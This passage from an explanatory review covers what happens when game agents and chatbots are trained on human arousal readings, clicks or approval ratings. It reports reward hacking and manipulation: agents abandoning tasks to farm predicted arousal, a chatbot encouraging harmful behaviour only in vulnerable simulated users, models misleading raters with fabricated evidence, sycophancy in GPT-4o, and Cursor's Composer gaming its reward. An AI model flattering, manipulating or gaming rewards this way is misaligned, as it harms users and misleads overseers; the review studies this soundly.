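where *n* is the number of peaks in the player's skin conductance. A camera supplies the sign, plus for a happy face and minus for an angry one. Three peaks and a smile therefore score 0.95, while three peaks and an angry face score −0.95. This is a reasonable attempt to add the valence that skin conductance lacks. But people can smile out of politeness, and the robot would also earn its full game score only when the player was losing.

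Chu and colleagues trained six learning algorithms on 232 recorded steps of play with five people, but did not test the resulting policies on players. One algorithm, under one group of settings, estimated a total future reward of 324. With a maximum reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With so little data, an agent can badly overestimate how well real people will respond to its actions.

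### Three games and three rewards

In *Affectively Framework*, the clearest test of mixing the rewards, Barthet, Gallotta and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play three video games for up to two minutes each. In Pirates, the player runs and jumps through a level collecting coins. In Heist, the player searches a building and shoots 25 enemies. In Solid Rally, the player races three other cars over three laps.

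The arousal signal came from more than 120 human sessions of each game, in which players rated their own arousal moment by moment. Every three seconds, a program compared the agent's situation with the human sessions, using details such as speed, health and score. It found the five most similar moments and checked whether the players' arousal had risen or fallen. If it had risen in four of five equally similar moments, the agent's arousal score was 0.8. Like the reward for rises described earlier, this one subtracted nothing when arousal fell.

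For each game, the researchers trained one agent on the task reward, one on arousal and one on an equal mix of the two. They then ran each agent 30 times. Task scores in the table are shares of the maximum.

| Player | Pirates: task | Pirates: arousal | Heist: task | Heist: arousal | Rally: task | Rally: arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Random actions | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
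| Task reward | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Equal mixture | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Arousal reward | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

The agents rewarded only for arousal scored zero on the task in all 90 runs, but they scored higher on arousal than the human players in every game. They quickly found an area near the start where the program predicted rising arousal, and they stayed there. In Pirates, for example, human players' arousal rose sharply in the opening seconds. An agent that stood still at the start kept resembling those players, so the program probably kept predicting another rise.

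A real player's arousal could hardly keep rising for two minutes while nothing happened, so much of the high arousal score is probably prediction error, similar to the errors that image searches can exploit in encoding models. The random agents' scores also suggest prediction error. These agents soon got stuck and received the same arousal value repeatedly, yet in two of the games they scored higher on arousal than people did.

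The equal mixture's results differed across the three games. In Pirates, the agent explored at first and reached a task score of 0.106 within the first 50 attempts, but then settled into standing near the start. In Heist, it scored less than half as much as the agent trained on the task alone. In Solid Rally, it drove better than the task-only agent but had the lowest arousal score in the table.

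That last result is hard to interpret because the researchers trained only one agent for each reward and game. The 30 runs show how consistently each agent played, but another round of training might have produced one that played differently, so the better driving could be luck. The zeros are more convincing, since the same failure occurred in three separately trained agents and the researchers could see how it happened.

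### When giving up the task pays

An earlier experiment, *Go-Blend Behavior and Affect* (Barthet, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2021), had a much milder result. It trained agents on a simple running game and rewarded them for matching the average player's arousal at each moment, not for maximizing it.

| Weight on arousal | Task score | Match with human arousal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
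| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

Human players scored 0.70 on the task, so the agent played about as well as they did even when the task made up only a quarter of its reward. Its score collapsed only when the task reward was removed.

A simple calculation helps explain why an equal mixture worked here but failed in Pirates. Suppose that giving up the task costs the agent *L* in task reward and gains it *G* in signal. Giving up pays if *wG* is greater than (1 − *w*)*L*, which means that

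*w* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

The differences between the task-only and arousal-only agents give rough values for *L* and *G*.

| Game | *L* | *G* | Giving up pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running game | 0.54 | 0.07 | *w* = 0.89 |
| Solid Rally | 0.41 | 0.17 | *w* = 0.71 |
| Pirates | 0.28 | 0.35 | *w* = 0.44 |
| Heist | 0.11 | 0.33 | *w* = 0.25 |

At a weight of 0.5, the formula correctly predicts that the agent will keep to the task in the running game and Solid Rally and abandon it in Pirates. It also predicts that the agent will abandon the task in Heist, where the mixed agent did poorly at the task but found little of the available arousal. The calculation is approximate because the final scores differ in scale and timing from the rewards used in training.

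In the running game, even random actions matched human arousal at 0.75, so the agent could gain almost nothing by neglecting the task. A designer can't calculate the safe weight from the formula before training, because *G* depends on the most effective trick the agent could find. If the agent later finds a better one, a previously safe weight may become unsafe.

### A racing agent built to explore

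In *Play with Emotion* (Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022), the agents played a two-lap version of Solid Rally. The learning algorithm saved the situations it had reached and returned to them to explore further, which made it less likely than an ordinary learner to get stuck near the start. The reward depended on the level of arousal, looked up in the human sessions, rather than on repeated rises in arousal.

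The agent trained on the game score averaged 12.3 out of a possible 16 points, and the agent trained to maximize arousal averaged 3.0. The arousal agent did not finish the first lap. It spent 60% of its time off the road and swerved even when it was on a good course. The researchers suggest that human players had rated their mistakes as arousing because mistakes are frustrating, and that the agent was recreating them. If so, this is a simple case of confusing arousal with valence, because the agent was trained to reproduce moments that players found arousing but unpleasant.

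Another agent was rewarded for matching the average arousal of 27 expert players at each moment. It averaged 11.0 points, although its reward did not include the score. The experts were driving well, and matching their arousal apparently required being in similar situations at similar times. Earlier experiments that imitated weaker players' arousal had not produced competent agents. Rewarding an agent for matching a target range or pattern can therefore be much safer than rewarding it for more arousal, but only if the target comes from people who are doing what the designer wants.

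Barthet and colleagues also used arousal to guide exploration. The agent was rewarded only for its game score, but the algorithm was more likely to resume exploring from situations where the agent's arousal matched the experts'. The average score rose from 12.3 to 13.3, though this could be chance, since each method had only three training runs. This use of a human signal is attractive because a misleading signal would waste some exploration but would not increase the reward for bad driving.

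### Do short training and infrequent rewards explain the failure?

The agents in the three-game experiment trained for only one million steps with default settings. They received the arousal reward only once every three seconds, which Barthet and colleagues consider a major limitation. They expect an algorithm that explores more to behave better.

Short training probably explains the results of the mixed agents, which had to work out how two differently timed rewards related to their actions. It may also explain why the task-only agents played worse than people. It is a weaker explanation for the agents trained only on arousal, because they had already passed the human arousal scores and their reward did not encourage them to do the task. The racing agent averaged only 3 points out of 16, even though its algorithm was designed for infrequent and misleading rewards and it looked up the arousal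 value after every quarter-second action.

A better version of the argument is that the most exciting parts of a game may come later, so an agent would have to play well to reach them. *PREFAB* (2026) offers some support from human data. In all three of its games, score was the game feature that correlated most strongly with changes in players' arousal. A more capable agent might therefore find that making progress brings more reward than standing at the start. In the racing study, however, the agent did explore, and its exploration led it to drive off the road.

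The same correlations fit the prediction that a signal's validity measured before optimization will overstate its validity afterward. Arousal and progress rose together in ordinary players, so a designer might reasonably have used arousal as the reward. But training produced agents that had high predicted arousal and made no progress.

### Nobody's arousal changed

In the arousal experiments, the agent took the place of the player, and the arousal signal came from ratings people had already given their own play, so the agent could not excite, frighten or deceive anyone. Its behavior shows that an agent will neglect a task to get a better reading, but not that it will learn to manipulate an observer. Because the data were self-ratings, they also can't show how skin conductance or heart rate would respond to such an agent.

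Barthet, Branco and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers*, came somewhat closer by training an agent to build racetracks for someone else to drive on. A simulated driver completed three laps of each track while a similar lookup predicted changes in arousal. When the agent tried to maximize arousal, the lookup predicted a rise 88% of the time, compared with 72% on randomly built tracks. Tracks designed to excite averaged 5.1 loops and bridges, versus 3.8 on tracks designed to calm. The researchers note that these pieces make driving errors more likely, which may partly explain why they raise arousal.

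Like the video system, this agent shapes another driver's experience. But that driver was a program that accelerated constantly and ignored the other cars, and all the human ratings came from a single track. Barthet and colleagues acknowledge that people might respond differently.

One of their results suggests that the predictions could be badly wrong. The researchers built a separate lookup for a group of expert players whose arousal rose sharply at the start and then gradually declined. The lookup predicted rising arousal 97% of the time on tracks designed to excite and 90% of the time on random tracks, probably because the researchers had discarded all changes smaller than 0.15. That would remove much of the gradual decline but keep the sharp early rise. The lookup could therefore rate a track as constantly exciting when these players would become less excited with every lap.

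## Does training on human approval lead systems to manipulate people?

Training on human approval can lead language models, the programs behind chatbots, to flatter, mislead, and sometimes manipulate people. The most serious manipulation, giving harmful advice only to vulnerable users, has appeared in experiments with simulated users. Evidence from real people mostly concerns flattery and convincing wrong answers, and the best-known experiment on wrong answers has serious flaws.

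Approval given by clicks or ratings is the closest tested case to approval read from the body. In both, a policy earns reward by affecting a person, whereas the agents rewarded for arousal had nobody to affect. The main difference is that a click is deliberate, so people can think about an answer before rating it, or not rate it at all. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot. A skin sensor gives a reading after every video, whether or not the viewer wants to approve of it.

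Clicks are therefore probably the safer signal. A viewer can press thumbs-down on the screaming face even while their skin conductance rises. But neither signal protects people from false beliefs. Someone told that their flight is booked will probably press thumbs-up and feel relieved, even if the booking doesn't exist.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated chatbot then talked to more simulated users.

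| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about a booking error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The good experience they had if they took the action | To leave out the dangers |
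| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The chatbot had been through safety training, but the harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded encouragement, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users independent-minded and rewarded the chatbot for giving them good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while advising the others properly. It could distinguish the two groups by background details in the conversation. Some of these details implied that the user was gullible, but the result did not depend on that hint.

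Some invented numbers show why such a small group can matter. Suppose that good advice earns 1 point from an ordinary user and −1 from a vulnerable one, and that harmful encouragement earns the reverse. With 2% vulnerable users, the average rewards are:

- good advice for everyone: 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96
- harmful encouragement for everyone: 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96
- harmful encouragement for vulnerable users only: 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.00

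Targeting vulnerable users earns the most, but it raises the average by only 0.04, so a developer watching the average might not notice. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

The remedies helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data made little difference in the therapy setting, even when they were up to three-quarters of the data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training.

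Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are somewhat protected because the model usually has no information about the individual rater. The video system's only viewer would lack this protection.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model then trains on those predictions.

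Wen and colleagues used two tasks. The first was to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for the choice. This task used two reward models, a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbots and a specific one trained on judgments of such arguments. The second task was to write programs, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests, because human raters mostly try simple tests. Forty-five people then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

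| | Questions, general reward | Questions, specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the specific reward, the raters did worse than if they had guessed between the two answers. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so raters relied on their own simple tests, which faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

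The question-answering results are weaker than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the language model could hardly learn to answer correctly. The reward model couldn't tell whether answers were correct because it didn't see the passages at all.

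Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages, a newer language model and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, but that model learned little. They tested only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human ratings. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but nobody has shown how much this affected the results.

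This is a serious problem for a claim about ordinary chatbot training, where developers would try to give the reward model the information it needs. It matters less for a physiological approval signal, because a skin sensor can't check an answer against a passage either. A policy trained on the sensor's readings would be rewarded for being right only if being right happened to change the reading.

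In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between approval and benefit in a shopping task. They trained one chatbot on ratings given right after a conversation and another on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next, such as the customer discovering that a television lacked the resolution they needed. A language model supplied both sets of ratings. Then 200 real people, each assigned a requirement, shopped with help from one of the chatbots.

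| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score was 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who saw only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

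The participants were not shopping for themselves, and people might check more carefully when spending their own money. Still, the result is discouraging for training on bodily signals, because skin conductance responds within seconds, usually long before a person knows whether advice was good. A designer could record the response again when the outcome is known, but would have to wait for the outcome and work out which advice caused it.

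### What happened in deployed chatbots

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

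The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended and changed its standing instructions. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that such feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. The company had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it believed that these changes and the new reward had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

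This was the company's early assessment and not a controlled experiment, so we can't tell how sycophantic the model would have been without the new reward. The warning signs before release are more informative. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the positive user results. Those results in effect measured user approval, which the model had been partly trained to get.

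Han and colleagues at Meta ran a cleaner test. They trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive a heart, then trained three chatbots that differed only in how much weight this prediction had in the reward. They tested each chatbot on at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
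| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The trained chatbots were more cheerful, and heart reactions increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. But users often give a heart to a friendly farewell, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one in the training data. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished talking. This is reward hacking, but hardly manipulation, since it deceived nobody. It also exploited users' habit of clicking a heart when saying goodbye, which may have no physiological equivalent.

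Before this training, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. It still predicted the direction of change afterward, but while hearts and helpfulness had generally increased together before, more hearts now came with less helpfulness. This fits the prediction that a signal's validity before optimization will overstate its validity afterward. Some of the drop in helpfulness may have occurred simply because giving hearts more weight left helpfulness with a smaller share of the total reward.

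A friendlier tone may also make models less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to be warm gave wrong answers about 7.6 percentage points more often on the original questions, and 11.0 points more often when the user also stated a belief. Those models were trained directly for warmth, not on approval, so this doesn't show that Meta's chatbots became less accurate.

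### Is approval training the source of the flattery?

Language models often give in to users before anyone trains them on approval. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 models through 741 saved stages of training. They gave each model a short moral story and a verdict it had supposedly just reached, then had a user state the opposite opinion. They measured how much more often the model abandoned its verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark.

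Most of the models already had this tendency before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one model, the increase in abandoned verdicts rose from 24 to 59 percentage points when the earlier training data began to include examples of instructions. The later training typically raised or lowered the increase by about 11 points.

Not all sycophancy, therefore, comes from approval training. But Huang and Cai studied whether models stick to a moral verdict, not whether they flatter or deceive people to earn good ratings. Their results are also compatible with OpenAI's account, since a tendency can exist before approval training and still grow when training rewards it.

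*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces that growth to a bias in people's comparisons of answers, which the reward model learns and passes on to the language model. The earlier exponential formula for trained outputs shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a model agrees with the user half the time before training, and agreement earns a bonus of *b*. If λ equals *b*, training raises the rate of agreement to 73%. If optimization is three times as strong, so that λ is *b*/3, the rate rises to 95%. The paper proposes a constraint that stops training from increasing agreement with the user but otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible.

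A reward model trained on broader criteria seems less biased than raw clicks. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. The study used 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over a person's judgment, such as by making a moral decision for them. Choosing the answer that the reward model scored highest, from as many as 32, neither raised nor lowered the rate of such responses much.

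### Are real people harder to manipulate?

A simulated user approves of whatever its instructions lead it to approve of, and it doesn't experience the consequences. Real people might notice the manipulation, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting. They reply that a small gullible minority is enough for training to produce manipulation, and they also cite Wen and colleagues' results with real raters. The second argument is weaker now that Micah Carroll, a member of their team, has helped show the flaws in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

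The best support for the objection comes from programming. Cursor trains its coding assistant, Composer, on how its users respond, and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do will complain. In one trial, users were 2.3% more likely to keep the new version's code edits, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%.

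Composer learned two forms of reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor's engineers found both problems and changed the reward. Neither trick involved persuading a user that bad code was good, perhaps because programmers can run the code to check.

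People asking for personal advice have no such test. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. It also found that people trusted the sycophantic models more.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used a program to look for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings were well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that a user had already acted against their own values. When the user had instead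 come to believe something false, ratings were still above average, presumably because the user had not noticed.

People chose whether to rate these conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated better answers. Still, the pattern suggests that real users rate harmful answers down when they recognize the harm, but often approve of them otherwise.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users who notice flattery stop conversing with the chatbot and use it only for practical tasks. That protects them but can make the ratings more misleading. Suppose 60 of 100 users like a flattering chatbot and 40 dislike it. If 30 of those 40 stop rating its conversations, approval rises from 60% to about 86% without anyone changing their mind.

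The evidence from deployed systems therefore addresses only part of the objection. It shows that real people reward flattery and warmth, and that training on their clicks can produce more of both. It does not show a chatbot learning from real users' ratings to single out vulnerable people. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for distortion in conversations with vulnerable users, but those users may also ask more often for the kind of help that carries this risk.
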